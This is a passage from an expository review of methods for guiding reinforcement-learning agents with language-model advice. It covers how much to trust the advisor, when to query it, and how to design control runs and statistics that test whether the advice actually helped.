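A designer can also give the learner the advice as information, without attaching a reward to it. *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (Jain and Grossmann, 2025) tests this in three BabyAI tasks. Every few steps, a language model receives the task, the agent's recent actions and a map of the grid drawn in text characters, and it suggests an action. The learner receives this hint alongside its normal observation, with a flag that shows whether a new hint is available. Ordinary PPO then trains the policy on the enlarged observation, so the agent can learn when to follow hints and when to ignore them.

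The researchers compared learners with no hints, hints from the language model, and perfect hints from a planning program. These are the success rates at the end of training:

| Task | No hints | Model hints every 10 steps | Model hints every 5 steps | Perfect hints every 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToObj (go to an object) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| OpenDoor (go to the specified door) | 74.2% | 74.3% | 75.0% | 96.4% |
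| PickupLoc (pick up an object, given its location) | 17.2% | 18.9% | 29.5% | 42.1% |

The paper's headline figure, a relative improvement of up to 71%, is the rise from 17.2% to 29.5% in PickupLoc. Most of that gain disappears when hints are given half as often. In OpenDoor, the model's hints added less than one percentage point, while perfect hints added 22. The learner could therefore use good advice there, but the model evidently didn't supply enough of it. In GoToObj, the final result had no room to improve, but the learner reached 50% success in 120,000 frames with hints, compared with 1.08 million without them.

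Part of the hints' benefit may come from the task description. The language model was told which object the agent had to pick up, whereas the basic learner didn't receive the written instruction. Among learners that did receive it, hints raised the success rate in PickupLoc from 15.9% to 20.4%, a much smaller improvement than for the basic learner.

Jain and Grossmann inspected 30 of the model's hints and judged 73% of them optimal. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 86%. The main comparison also has no condition with deliberately wrong hints, so it is stronger evidence that the learner can benefit from fairly good advice than that it learns to ignore bad advice.

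The method leaves the reward unchanged, and a policy that ignores every hint remains available, so the best achievable result can't get worse. But training may not find that policy. A learner that receives mostly good hints early on may come to depend on them, and then do badly where the hints are wrong or after someone switches off the language model to save money. The hints cost a considerable amount, since a run of 5 million frames with a hint every five steps needs about a million.

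## Deciding how much to trust the advisor and when to ask it

Jain and Grossmann left the learner to discover which hints to follow. A designer can instead decide how much weight to give each answer and when to ask for one. The weight depends mainly on how often the advisor is right. The value of asking also depends on what the learner would do without the advisor, because even a perfectly reliable answer doesn't help if the learner would have taken the right action anyway.

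Researchers had published answers to both problems by 2013, when the advisor was a person or another trained agent.

### Approvals as evidence

*Policy Shaping* introduced an algorithm called Advise, for a learner whose trainer watches it and labels some of its actions "right" or "wrong". Earlier methods usually converted such labels into rewards, so the designer had to choose how large the rewards should be. Advise treats each label as evidence about which action is best. It needs one number, C, the probability that a label is correct. If Δ is the number of approvals an action has received in a given state minus the number of disapprovals, the probability that the action is best is

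C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. The odds start out even, and each approval multiplies them by C/(1 − C). If C is 0.7, one approval gives a probability of 0.70, two give 0.84 and three give 0.93. An approval and a disapproval cancel out. If C is 0.5, the labels carry no information, and the result is 0.5 however many there are. (When only one action can be best in each state, a label on one action also says something about the others, and the full version of the formula includes this.)

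The learner also uses its own experience to estimate how likely each action is to be the best. It does this with Bayesian Q-learning, sampling from the probability distribution it keeps for each Q-value. Advise multiplies these estimates by the probabilities from the labels and rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the learner's experience gives left a probability of 0.8 and right a probability of 0.2. With C at 0.7, one approval of right raises its probability only to 0.37, but three approvals raise it to 0.76. As the learner gains experience, its own probabilities move towards 0 or 1, and more approvals are needed to overturn them. The advice therefore loses influence fastest in the states the learner knows best, without a preset schedule.

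The researchers tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated trainer whose frequency and accuracy they could control. When the trainer correctly labelled every action, Advise did much better than three other methods in both games. When the trainer labelled half the actions and was right 80% of the time, Advise did best in Frogger, but a method that adds a bonus to approved actions did better in Pac-Man. The other methods let the influence of feedback decay at a fixed rate, and on a larger Frogger board with 33,360 states, the settings that had suited the small board left their feedback with almost no effect. Advise still helped on the larger board.

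In these comparisons, however, the researchers gave Advise the true value of C. In a further test, the labels were right 80% of the time, but the researchers set C to other values. With C at 0.55, Advise learned little faster than an unadvised learner. With C at 1.0, it learned faster than with the correct value, although the researchers warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse final policy, especially when feedback is rare. They left estimating C during training to future work. A single value of C would also suit a language model poorly, since its reliability can vary by topic.

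### Three answers, or one answer three times

Advise multiplies the odds once for every label, which is valid only if the errors are independent. *Policy Shaping* assumes that the trainer knows the right answer and that noise occasionally corrupts the label, which makes independence plausible. But a language model's errors are often systematic. If it treats any key as able to open any door, it will probably make the same mistake when a program repeats the question.

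Suppose that a model is right 70% of the time about whether an action is best, and it approves the same action three times. If the answers were independent, the probability that it is right would be 0.93. If the second and third answers were bound to repeat the first, they would add nothing, and the probability would still be 0.70. Real answers fall somewhere in between. A simple way to represent this is to suppose that the three answers are copies of a single answer with some probability, and independent otherwise:

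| Chance that the answers are copies | Probability that three approvals are right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.93 |
| 20% | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.70 |

Even a 20% chance of copying removes about two-fifths of the benefit of asking three times. A program that wrongly treats repeated answers as independent becomes more overconfident with each one. After ten copied approvals, the formula gives a probability of 99.98%. In the left-and-right example, this would overrule a learner that was 80% sure of the other action, even though the ten approvals are really one answer.

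Answers from repeated calls to one model are usually closer to copies than to independent answers. The calls use the same network and prompt, so they differ only in the random choice of words. That randomness produces different answers when the model gives several options a similar probability, but if the model confidently misreads the map, it will repeat the error in nearly every call. Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning*, also point out that repeated calls on one prompt tend to reproduce a single error.

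Asking the model the same question again is a reasonable way to catch guesses, since a guess is likely to change from call to call. But this measures how consistent the answers are, and consistent answers can be wrong. Rewording the prompt or consulting a second model should make the errors less alike, though models trained on similar text may share some misconceptions. The learner's own rewards are better evidence because they come from the environment rather than from the model's training text.

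### Teaching on a budget

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, studied when to give advice if the supply is limited. Their teacher was an agent that had already learned the task. It could tell a student which action to take on 1,000 occasions in Pac-Man, about half the number of steps in one good game, or on 100 occasions in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They compared four ways of spending this budget:

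1. Early advising uses it up in the first states that the student meets.
2. Importance advising saves it for states where the choice of action matters.
3. Mistake correcting also requires the student to announce its intended action, and the teacher intervenes only if that action is wrong.
4. Predictive advising replaces the announcement with a prediction based on the student's recent behaviour.

The teacher measures the importance of a state by the difference between its best and worst Q-values:

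I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Suppose Pac-Man is next to a ghost, where the best move is worth 400 points and the worst 50. The importance of this state is the difference, 350. In an empty corridor where the moves are worth 400 and 395, the importance is only 5, so advice would hardly help.

The same amount of advice had different effects depending on when the teacher gave it. In Pac-Man, when teacher and student used the same learning algorithm and the same description of the game, importance advising did slightly better than early advising, and mistake correcting did better still. Predictive advising also did well there, with 79% to 86% of its predictions correct. In Mountain Car, only about half of its predictions were correct, and predictive advising lost its advantage. Torrey and Taylor tried ten importance thresholds for each teacher and reported results for the best one, so a user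 who had to choose a threshold in advance would probably gain somewhat less.

The best time to give advice depended on the student. Students with a simple description of the game, who had less to learn, gained most when the teacher gave nearly all its advice in the first ten episodes. Early advice did not significantly help students with a richer description, and the best mistake-correcting teacher for them spread its advice over 100 episodes.

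The students' starting Q-values mattered too, as they do in potential-based shaping. High starting values made students slow to repeat actions the teacher had recommended, so Torrey and Taylor used low ones in all their experiments.

Their method relies on a kind of teacher that a language model can't easily replace. The teacher was an expert with accurate Q-values, so it could tell which states were important. Torrey and Taylor write that compensating for error, a major concern in work with human teachers, was not an important issue in their own work. With a language model, the program usually has to judge importance from the learner's own estimates, which are least accurate at the start of training, when advice could help most.

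### Guidance that fades

A simpler policy is to trust the advisor heavily at first and less as training goes on. In 2024, Zhou, Hu and colleagues, in *Large Language Model as a Policy Teacher for Training Reinforcement Learning Agents*, applied it to a language model that chooses among ready-made skills, such as exploring, going to an object or picking it up. The learner is trained to minimise

L = L_RL + λH

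where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, H measures how far the learner's choices differ from the teacher's, and λ is the weight on imitation. The weight falls in a straight line, stays at a small constant value for a while, and then drops to zero. From then on, only the task reward guides the learner. The finished agent doesn't need the language model at all, which is a considerable saving, since the learner in these experiments had 24,000 parameters and the language model 130 billion.

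Fading out the language model's guidance let the learner outperform it. In ColoredDoorKey, a MiniGrid task, a door opens only with a key of the same colour. Given a red key, a blue key and a blue door, the model might suggest picking up the red key. Acting alone, the model earned an average return of 0.52, while the learner it had taught reached 0.77. In the simplest task, where any key would work, the model alone succeeded almost every time, so the learner had little to correct.

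The schedule is a guess, made before training, about when the learner will no longer need the teacher's advice. Like the shrinking weight in policy invariant explicit shaping, it treats reliable and unreliable answers alike. Zhou and colleagues did use the model's uncertainty in another way, by asking the same question several times and having the learner imitate the mixture of answers. In a task with two usable exits, the learner needed less training to succeed with this mixture than with a single definite answer. But answers vary in that task because either exit works, not because the model is unsure, so the test doesn't show that repeating a question detects mistakes. Using the probabilities that the model assigned to its options worked about as well and required fewer calls, though not every provider makes those probabilities available.

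In *LaGO*, Liu, Huang and Wu (2026) kept the weight on imitation constant. They fine-tuned a language model on expert demonstrations and trained a small PPO learner to stay close to its choices. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the average success rate on the Meta-World robot tasks rose from 2.7% to 15.2%. With the much smaller TinyLlama, the guided learner sometimes did worse than plain PPO. The language model acting alone outperformed the learners it guided, the reverse of what happened in ColoredDoorKey. The learner was far smaller than the language model, so the constant weight may not be the cause. But a constant imitation penalty keeps pulling the learner towards the language model's mistakes even after the learner has enough experience to correct them.

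### Screening the answers and storing them

*MIRA* (Nourzad and Joe-Wong, 2026) combines fading with a screening step and a memory. Before training, a language model suggests subgoals and short sequences of actions, which the system stores in a graph. During training, the learner adds its own successful sequences, and these gradually replace poorer suggestions. The system queries the model again only when the stored material has been of almost no use for several episodes in a row. This rule takes little computation because it doesn't require estimating how useful the next answer will be.

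The stored advice affects learning through the advantage, a figure that PPO uses to estimate how much better an action is than the learner's average action in the same state. The system replaces the advantage A with

Ã = ηA + ξU

where U is high when the learner's behaviour resembles a promising stored sequence with a similar goal. Early in training, a learner that has seen almost no reward has advantages near zero, so U supplies most of the direction. Later, η rises to 1 and ξ falls to 0.

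New answers must pass a confidence test. If the model's word probabilities are available, the program averages them over the whole answer. Otherwise, it requests several answers and keeps a suggestion only if most of them share it. Nourzad and Joe-Wong acknowledge that some confident errors get through. The agreement test is especially likely to miss the repeated misconceptions described above, because most of the answers will share the same error.

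The memory greatly reduced the number of queries. In a MiniGrid task with a key, a door and distracting objects, MIRA made about 30 queries per run, while the method of Zhou and colleagues made more than 500. Zhou and colleagues' method learned faster at first, but the two finished with similar returns. A short companion paper, *Memory-Based Advantage Shaping for LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reports returns of 0.898 for the memory method and 0.912 for the method of Zhou and colleagues on unseen layouts of a DoorKey task, a difference that is not statistically significant. The main MIRA experiments used only four seeds, too few to rule out a modest difference in returns, but the reduction in queries is too large to be due to chance.

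The tests of bad advice are less convincing. In one, Nourzad and Joe-Wong switched off the screening and replaced the language model with a different one late in training. Learning slowed and the final return fell slightly, but performance didn't collapse. But by the time of the switch, the learner was competent and the weight on stored advice had shrunk, so bad advice could do the least harm.

Using a different model from the start made a much bigger difference. With Gemma 3, the learner did badly because the model recommended checking the door after every pickup, which wasted steps. Asking the model again would not expose an error like this, because the error is consistent.

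### Trust based on the model's uncertainty

Shoaeinaeini and Harrison (2024), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, set the weight separately for each piece of advice. Their advisor was BERT, an early language model, which they fine-tuned on 21,500 game states labelled with the correct action. It chose the right action in 90% of cases. To estimate its uncertainty, they used Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same input through the network several times and switches off a random 10% of its units each time. The system averages the resulting action probabilities and computes their entropy, H, a measure of how evenly they are spread. It then mixes the advisor's probabilities with the learner's:

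P = (1 − H) × P_advisor + H × P_learner

Suppose there are five actions, and H is scaled to equal 1 when all five are equally likely. The learner gives "forward" a probability of 0.1. If the advisor gives it 0.9 and divides the rest evenly, H is about 0.29 and the combined probability of "forward" is 0.67. If the advisor is less certain, giving "forward" 0.4 and the other actions 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, H is about 0.88 and the combined probability is only 0.14.

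This resembles Advise, but the weight depends only on the advisor's uncertainty. In the first case, the advisor's weight is 71% whether the learner has played ten episodes or ten thousand, so a confidently wrong advisor keeps its influence even as the learner becomes more certain. Advise avoids this problem by multiplying the two sets of probabilities.

The researchers compared the methods in a MiniGrid task with three stages. The score is the area under the learning curve, so it rewards both fast learning and good final performance:

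| Method | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| No guidance | 938 |
| Dropout, with the advisor's weight falling steadily to zero | 2,978 |
| Weight set by uncertainty, without dropout | 4,240 |
| Weight set by uncertainty, with dropout | 4,319 |

Guidance clearly helped, as expected from an advisor trained on correct answers to the same task. Dropout itself added less than 2%, which could easily be luck because every run used the same seed. With dropout, the system flagged 80% of wrong answers as uncertain, up from 76%, but it still treated the other 20% as confident.

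The large gap between the uncertainty-based weight and the steadily declining weight is also hard to interpret. Under the declining schedule, rewards fell as the advisor's weight fell, which suggests that the learner had relied on the advisor without learning to replace it. The uncertainty-based method never withdrew the advisor, which was right 90% of the time. A run with a constant weight would have shown how much of the gap came from responding to uncertainty and how much from keeping a good advisor. *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping* (2026) continues this line of work.

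In a smaller version of the environment, the advisor was more accurate, at 93%, but the guided learner scored slightly lower. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison attribute this to the advisor's greater overconfidence in the easier setting. With one seed, that is only a possible explanation, but an advisor can become more accurate while becoming less aware of its errors.

### Putting a price on the next answer

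An agent can also be trained to decide when to ask. When2Ask (Hu et al., 2023) uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to avoid queries it doesn't need. Zhou et al. point out that such an agent still needs access to the language model after training.

Shihab and colleagues tried to calculate what an answer would be worth before paying for it. Their method doesn't simply ask when the learner is uncertain, because uncertainty may have no bearing on the decision. A learner may have no idea how much reward lies ahead and still be sure which way to go. At each step, the controller works as follows:

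1. The learner proposes an action of its own.
2. The controller predicts which answers the advisor might give, including one that the program can't read, and how likely each is.
3. For each possible answer, it works out what the learner would then do and estimates the value of that decision.
4. It averages these values and subtracts the value of acting without asking. The result, Δ̂, is the expected benefit of a query. (It is unrelated to the Δ in Advise.)
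5. It queries the advisor only if

Δ̂ − β ≥ c

where c is the price of a call and β is a margin for error in the estimate. Suppose that the learner is about to try an action worth 0.40. The controller expects, with a probability of 0.6, that the advisor will recommend an action worth 0.50, and otherwise that the answer will change nothing. The expected benefit is 0.6 × 0.10, or 0.06. With a margin of 0.02, the query is worthwhile at a price of 0.03 but not at 0.05.

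A second rule decides whether to act on the answer. The controller keeps a lower and an upper estimate of the value of every action, and it accepts a recommended action only if

lower estimate of that action ≥ highest upper estimate of any action − ε

where ε is a tolerance. If the recommended action's lower estimate is 0.45 and the highest upper estimate is 0.60, the action passes with a tolerance of 0.2 and fails with 0.1. It must also have an expected value at least as high as that of the learner's own choice. Separating the two rules means that a low price never turns into automatic obedience. When answers are free, the controller may ask constantly, but each recommendation still has to pass.

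### Far fewer calls and a small gain

Shihab and colleagues tested the controller on two BabyAI tasks, GoToObj and GoToLocal, with two small Qwen2.5 models as advisors. Each of the 20 seeds ran for 60 episodes of at most 64 steps. These are the average returns and the total number of calls:

| Task | Method | Return, 1.5B advisor | Calls | Return, 7B advisor | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToObj | Never ask | 0.093 | 0 | 0.093 | 0 |
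| GoToObj | Always ask | 0.056 | 3,408 | 0.057 | 3,403 |
| GoToObj | Ask when uncertain | 0.087 | 557 | 0.086 | 557 |
| GoToObj | Value-of-advice controller | 0.122 | 75 | 0.123 | 82 |
| GoToLocal | Never ask | 0.124 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |
| GoToLocal | Always ask | 0.054 | 3,413 | 0.061 | 3,391 |
| GoToLocal | Ask when uncertain | 0.111 | 585 | 0.111 | 585 |
| GoToLocal | Value-of-advice controller | 0.116 | 59 | 0.117 | 65 |

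On GoToObj, the controller improved on never asking by 0.029 ± 0.016 with the smaller advisor and 0.030 ± 0.015 with the larger one (95% intervals). Both gains remain significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The controller made little more than one call per episode, over 97% fewer than always asking. On GoToLocal, its average was slightly below that of the learner that never asked. Over both tasks together, the gain was 0.011 ± 0.015, which is not significant.

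Always asking the advisor was significantly worse than never asking on both tasks, because the advisor's poor recommendations overrode the learner at almost every step, even as the learner improved. This suggests that more advice can hurt performance as well as waste money. However, the result comes from two small models released in 2024, and a more accurate advisor might well reverse it.

The gain on GoToObj could have come from choosing the right moments to call the advisor or simply from making a sensible number of calls. To separate these explanations, the researchers reran the controller against two simpler methods that made nearly the same number of calls, one at random times and the other as early as possible. The controller beat random placement only on GoToObj with the smaller advisor, by 0.019 ± 0.018. It had no significant advantage over early calls in any of the four combinations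 of task and advisor, even though its rule was much more complicated. Torrey and Taylor had improved on early advising in 2013, but their teacher had accurate Q-values to identify important states, and this learner did not.

The benefit also faded over a run of 500 episodes. The controller was ahead at episodes 60 and 120, but by the end its lead over never asking was only 0.016 ± 0.022. Making the calls early did about as well as the controller throughout. The longer run reduced exploration more slowly than the main experiment did, so it doesn't cleanly test how long the original gain would last.

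The controller does have one practical advantage, since nobody has to choose a budget. In the comparison, the early method took its number of calls from the controller. When Shihab and colleagues instead selected one fixed budget on four tasks and applied it to a fifth, the controller's average return was slightly closer than that budget's to the best achievable with a fixed budget, though they give no uncertainty ranges. Raising the penalty per call also reduces calls as intended. On GoToObj, the average number of calls per episode fell from 4.16 with no penalty to 0.56 at a penalty of 0.01, and to zero at 0.05.

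But the controller can't detect when advice is useless. It kept making about 60 calls on GoToLocal without benefit, and about 90 on another task that the learner could already solve.

### Checks that reject good advice

When the researchers deliberately corrupted half the answers, the rule for accepting answers let through about 47% of the corrupted ones and only 65% of the correct ones. With the rule switched off, the agent acted on every corrupted answer, but returns still rose by 0.022 ± 0.022 on one task and 0.026 ± 0.015 on the other. In these tasks, rejecting a third of the correct answers apparently hurt returns more than rejecting half of the corrupted ones helped. The opposite could be true in tasks where a single wrong action does serious damage.

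The margin β has a similar problem. Shihab and colleagues prove that the controller never asks when the answer is worth less than the penalty for asking, provided that β covers the error in every estimate. A margin large enough for the proof was about 2.14, which is more than any answer could be worth in these tasks, so the controller never asked and behaved exactly like the learner without advice. The useful results typically came from a margin of 0.002 or 0.003, which is too small for the proof to apply.

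The smaller margin came from simulated comparisons of asking and not asking. It was meant to cover the error 90% of the time, and it did so 97% of the time across all situations. But in most situations a query makes no difference, so the error is easy to cover. In situations where asking was estimated to help, coverage fell to 47%. Fitting separate margins for these situations and the rest raised it to 85%, still below the target.

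The margin was also identical for the two advisors, because the recommended action almost never changed the decision in the simulated comparisons. The margin therefore could not be used to tell which advisor was more reliable.

The same design timed its queries well when the true value of advice was available. In a small artificial task where the learner has to find the right sequence of actions, the researchers calculated the exact value of each query and used those values to calibrate the controller. Over 24 seeds, it achieved 47% of the improvement that perfect advice would have brought, with an average of 0.12 queries per episode, compared with 7.8 for a learner that always asked.

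## Testing whether the advice helped

An advised learner may outscore an unadvised one for reasons other than good advice. It may have had more training, a fuller description of the task or a better method of exploration. It may even have learned nothing and earned its score by following the language model's recommendations. To judge a claimed gain, one can first list every difference between the two learners, then look for a run that isolates each one.

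### The comparison runs

| Comparison run | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| No advice, with the same total training | The learner would have done as well alone |
| Advice carried out with no learning | The advisor did the task and the learner added nothing |
| Same number of calls at random moments | Advice helps whenever it comes, so the timing is irrelevant |
| Same number of calls, all early | A head start is enough, so a rule for choosing moments is unnecessary |
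| General exploration bonus | Any encouragement to explore would have helped |
| Hand-written equivalent | A person could have got the same gain with a few lines of code |
| Advice with its content removed | The form of the advice helps, whatever its meaning |

Few experiments need every run. The two runs with matched numbers of calls matter only when a method is claimed to pick good times to ask for advice. Shihab and colleagues ran both and found no significant advantage over early calls. The number of calls has to match exactly, so in their random run they carried any shortfall forward until the totals agreed.

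Running the language model's advice on its own, with no learning, can change how the results are interpreted. In ColoredDoorKey, the trained learner outperformed the language model that had advised it, but on the Meta-World robot tasks, the language model alone outperformed the learners it guided. The trained learner should also be tested without the advisor, because a score that includes the advisor's moves is weak evidence of what the learner can do.

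Comparing a language model's advice with an exploration bonus is fair only if someone has tuned the bonus. Wang and colleagues compared their refined reward code with random network distillation (RND), which gives the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. They initially set the weight of the bonus to 0.1 for every task. On DoorKey-5×5, RND succeeded in 13.2% of episodes at that weight, and the refined code succeeded in 99.7%. When they lowered the weight to 0.01, RND succeeded in 100%. Plain PPO had already reached 99.8%, so the higher weight was hurting performance. On DoorKey-8×8, RND did not exceed 1% at any of the three weights they tried, so the refined code kept its advantage on that task.

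Comparing the language model's advice with a hand-written equivalent shows what the model contributes beyond saving a designer some work. On DoorKey-8×8, the hand-written reward did slightly better than the refined code, so any benefit from the model there was convenience. The prompts also need to match. When Wang and colleagues gave the one-shot prompt the same warnings as the refinement prompt, none of the six remaining differences was significant.

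Researchers can test advice against a version with its content removed, much as they test a drug against a placebo. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (2022) did this with two exploration methods that use short written messages, such as "go to the yellow door". The researchers replaced each message with an arbitrary identifier, so the learner could tell messages apart but not use their meaning. Learners with identifiers stayed competitive. Real words improved the overall score of one method by 32% and made no significant difference to the other. Much of the benefit therefore came from sorting situations into useful groups, which doesn't depend on the meaning of the words.

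A placebo can still contain useful advice. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024) asked a language model for goals in Crafter without describing the player's situation. Performance fell significantly, but over five seeds the learner still had some advantage over other recent methods. Many of the "random" goals were sensible because the model still had general knowledge of the game. This control measures the value of telling the model the player's current situation. To remove the general knowledge as well, the program would have to draw verbs and nouns at random.

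### Counting the whole cost

Trial runs count as training, even when the method discards the learners trained in them. Wang and colleagues' results on Hopper, one of their simulated running tasks, show how much this can matter. For these tasks, they adapted their refinement procedure to judge trial runs by the trend in the return instead of the success rate. The procedure used up to three trial runs of 200 episodes before training the final learner.

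| Learner | Trial episodes | Final training episodes | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0 | 1,000 | 453 |
| Refined reward code | up to 600 | 1,000 | 472 |
| Ordinary reward, same total | 0 | 1,600 | 882 |

If the last row is left out, the language model seems to have improved the return by about 4%, which is small compared with the variation between seeds. Including that row removes even this gain, because using all 1,600 episodes to train without the language model would have worked far better. The plain learner was evidently still improving quickly at 1,000 episodes. The gain on DoorKey-8×8 remains under the same comparison, because extra training barely helped the plain learner there.

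On both DoorKey tasks, learners with refined code reached 80% success in fewer episodes than learners with hand-written rewards, but the count starts after refinement ends. Wang and colleagues state this, though a reader who skims the chart could miss it.

Comparing learners by episode can also be misleading. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) recommends giving every learner the same number of steps when measuring performance during learning. In its example, one agent explores for 9,999 steps in its first episode, while another reaches the goal in 100. By the second episode the first agent may look like the faster learner, though it has had about a hundred times as much experience. In a grid world this bias can work against the advised learner, because if advice helps it reach the goal sooner, its episodes end earlier and it has fewer steps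 to learn from.

An evaluation should also count calls to the language model. Hounwanou and colleagues advise logging them for each episode, because a system that replans at every subgoal makes more calls as tasks get longer. Tests in a small room may therefore understate how many calls a method needs in a large one.

### Seeds and repeated tests

*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how the number of seeds determines the chance of a wrong conclusion. Suppose success rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, about the figure for refined code on KeyCorridor. An experiment then needs about 36 seeds per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 20 points at the 5% significance level. With five seeds per method, the chance is about 15%. The observed difference would typically have to exceed 40 points to be significant,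 so a significant result from such a small experiment would probably be larger than the true difference.

*Position* (2024), a paper on benchmarking, sets a stricter standard of at least 100 seeds per algorithm and environment. It reports that a common kind of confidence interval often misses the true value when there are few seeds. It estimates that meeting the standard would take at least 20 to 50 times as much computation. The 100-seed figure comes from ranking many algorithms over many environments, so a comparison of two learners on one task may need fewer. Still, most of the experiments on language-model advice use between three and twenty seeds.

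Using the same seeds for both methods can make the comparison more precise. If a seed produces an easy sequence of rooms, both learners benefit, so the difference between their scores varies less than either score does.

A study that makes many comparisons is also likely to find some differences by luck. If advice has no effect at all, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one apparently significant result. Holm's correction, which Shihab and colleagues used, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. In their set of 20 matched-call comparisons, the smallest p-value therefore had to be below 0.0025 before correction to count as significant. The number of tests should include every game, model and setting that the researchers tried, because leaving some out makes the correction too weak.

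### A tutoring study with 54 combinations

In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Convergence using Pre-trained Large Language Models as Tutors*, Toral and Lazebnik (2025) paired three tutors (Llama 3.1, Vicuna and DeepSeek-R1) with three learning algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C) in Blackjack, Snake and Connect Four. They ran each pair in each game with and without reuse of advice, for a total of 54 combinations. At each step, the learner took the tutor's action with a probability that fell steadily from 1 to 0.1 and then stayed at 0.1. With reuse, the system stored each answer and could repeat it up to three times when the same state recurred.

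Their abstract claims that tutoring significantly accelerates learning. The score behind this claim is the average height of the learning curve, scaled to run from 0 to 1. DeepSeek's average was 0.606, against 0.581 for the untutored learners. But the published scores cover only 40 of the 54 combinations, and DeepSeek appears in just four of them, all with DQN in Blackjack or Snake. The untutored average covers all three algorithms in all three games. Matching each tutored run with the untutored run for the same algorithm and game gives a different picture:

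| Tutor | Average score | Matched untutored average | Runs above their own baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 0.579 | 0.581 | 9 of 18 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.581 | 4 of 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.606 | 0.496 | 2 of 4 |

Over all 40 runs, the tutored learners averaged 0.565 and their matched baselines 0.573, so the general acceleration no longer appears. DeepSeek's lead grows, but all of it comes from Snake. The untutored DQN learner scored 0.370 there, the lowest of the nine baselines, and every tutored run beat it. In Blackjack, DeepSeek's two runs were slightly below the baseline. Each result comes from only three repetitions, so DeepSeek may be a good Snake tutor, or the baseline may have been low by chance.

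The study also lacks a run in which the tutor plays alone. On the published schedule, the tutor would choose about 15% to 19% of all moves, depending on the game, and would still be choosing a tenth of moves at the end of training. Because the score counts reward collected during training, the tutor's moves could raise or lower it, depending on how well the tutor plays, without affecting what the learner learned.

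Toral and Lazebnik report that reusing advice shortened training further but made convergence less stable. In the published scores, reuse did better in 10 of 20 pairs. An average over the whole curve can't show instability, but instability is plausible because the system repeats wrong answers as readily as right ones. The time saved was mostly time spent waiting for the tutor to answer. In Blackjack, DeepSeek took about 30 seconds per answer, so reusing about 900 answers saved 450 minutes. An agent without a tutor has no such wait, and Toral and Lazebnik acknowledge that training with a tutor takes considerably longer.

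### Damaging the advice on purpose

All these comparisons test the advice that the researchers happened to have. A designer also needs to know what happens when the advisor is worse than expected. The cleanest way to find out is to start with advice that works, damage a known part of it, and measure how well the damaged advice performs by itself and how well the learner performs when it receives that advice.

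Kadkol and Wong (2026) ran this test in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, using UnlockPickup, a MiniGrid task in which the agent fetches a key, unlocks a door, puts the key down and collects a box from the next room. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote an advice policy, a program that recommends an action in every state. The program divides the task into eight sub-skills: finding the key, picking it up, going to the door, opening it, carrying the key to a free spot, dropping it, finding the box and picking it up.

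The researchers chose five of these sub-skills (finding the key, picking it up, going to the door, opening it and finding the box) and replaced one or two at a time with random actions. This gave five versions with one damaged sub-skill and ten with two. They compared a DQN learner without advice, the damaged advice carried out with no learning, and a DQN learner that used the damaged advice. These are the results for four of the single replacements, averaged over five seeds:

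| Sub-skill replaced by random actions | Return of the advice alone | Return of the advised learner |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the door | about 0.88 | about 0.9 within roughly 0.5 million steps |
| Picking up the key | about 0.88 | about 0.9 within roughly 0.5 million steps |
| Going to the door | about 0.56 | similar, after a short delay |
| Finding the box | about 0.2 | similar, but only near the end of training |

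The unadvised learner's return stayed near zero throughout. Most learners with two damaged sub-skills reached a high return within 1 to 1.5 million steps. The slowest, which had lost both going to the door and finding the box, levelled off at around 0.6, with large differences between seeds.

Each version in the table has one of eight sub-skills damaged, yet following the advice alone earns from 0.2 to 0.88. The share of wrong rules is therefore a poor measure of how bad the advice is. The learner surpassed the advice where following it alone earned 0.56 or 0.2, so it must have done more than follow its instructions. Where the advice alone earned 0.88, the learner had little room to do better.

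### Copying actions or recognising promising states

The learners in the table did not start by copying the advice. Kadkol and Wong used a method they call value warmstart:

1. The damaged advice plays 200 episodes, and the system keeps them all, including the failures.
2. A network learns to imitate the advice using only what the learner can see. (The advice program has access to the whole state.)
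3. The imitator plays another 200 episodes, and the system records how much discounted reward followed each observation.
4. A second network learns to predict that reward from the observation.
5. The prediction becomes the starting Q-value of every action in that situation.

The learner starts with estimates of which situations tend to lead to success, but these estimates don't rank the actions within a situation. Wiewiora showed that setting initial Q-values is equivalent to potential-based shaping, which may explain why this is safe, although the result assumes a table of values and a neural network only approximates one.

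For comparison, Kadkol and Wong trained learners whose starting Q-values came directly from the advised actions in successful episodes. These learners began well because they reproduced the advice, but their returns collapsed to near zero between 0.5 and 1 million steps. With one damaged sub-skill, returns recovered to only about 0.4 to 0.7 by 2 million steps, and one version with two damaged sub-skills reached about 0.2. The researchers attribute the collapse to further training, which they say overwrote the copied behaviour before the learner had found a way around the damaged part. Learners that used value warmstart began near zero and rose without a collapse.

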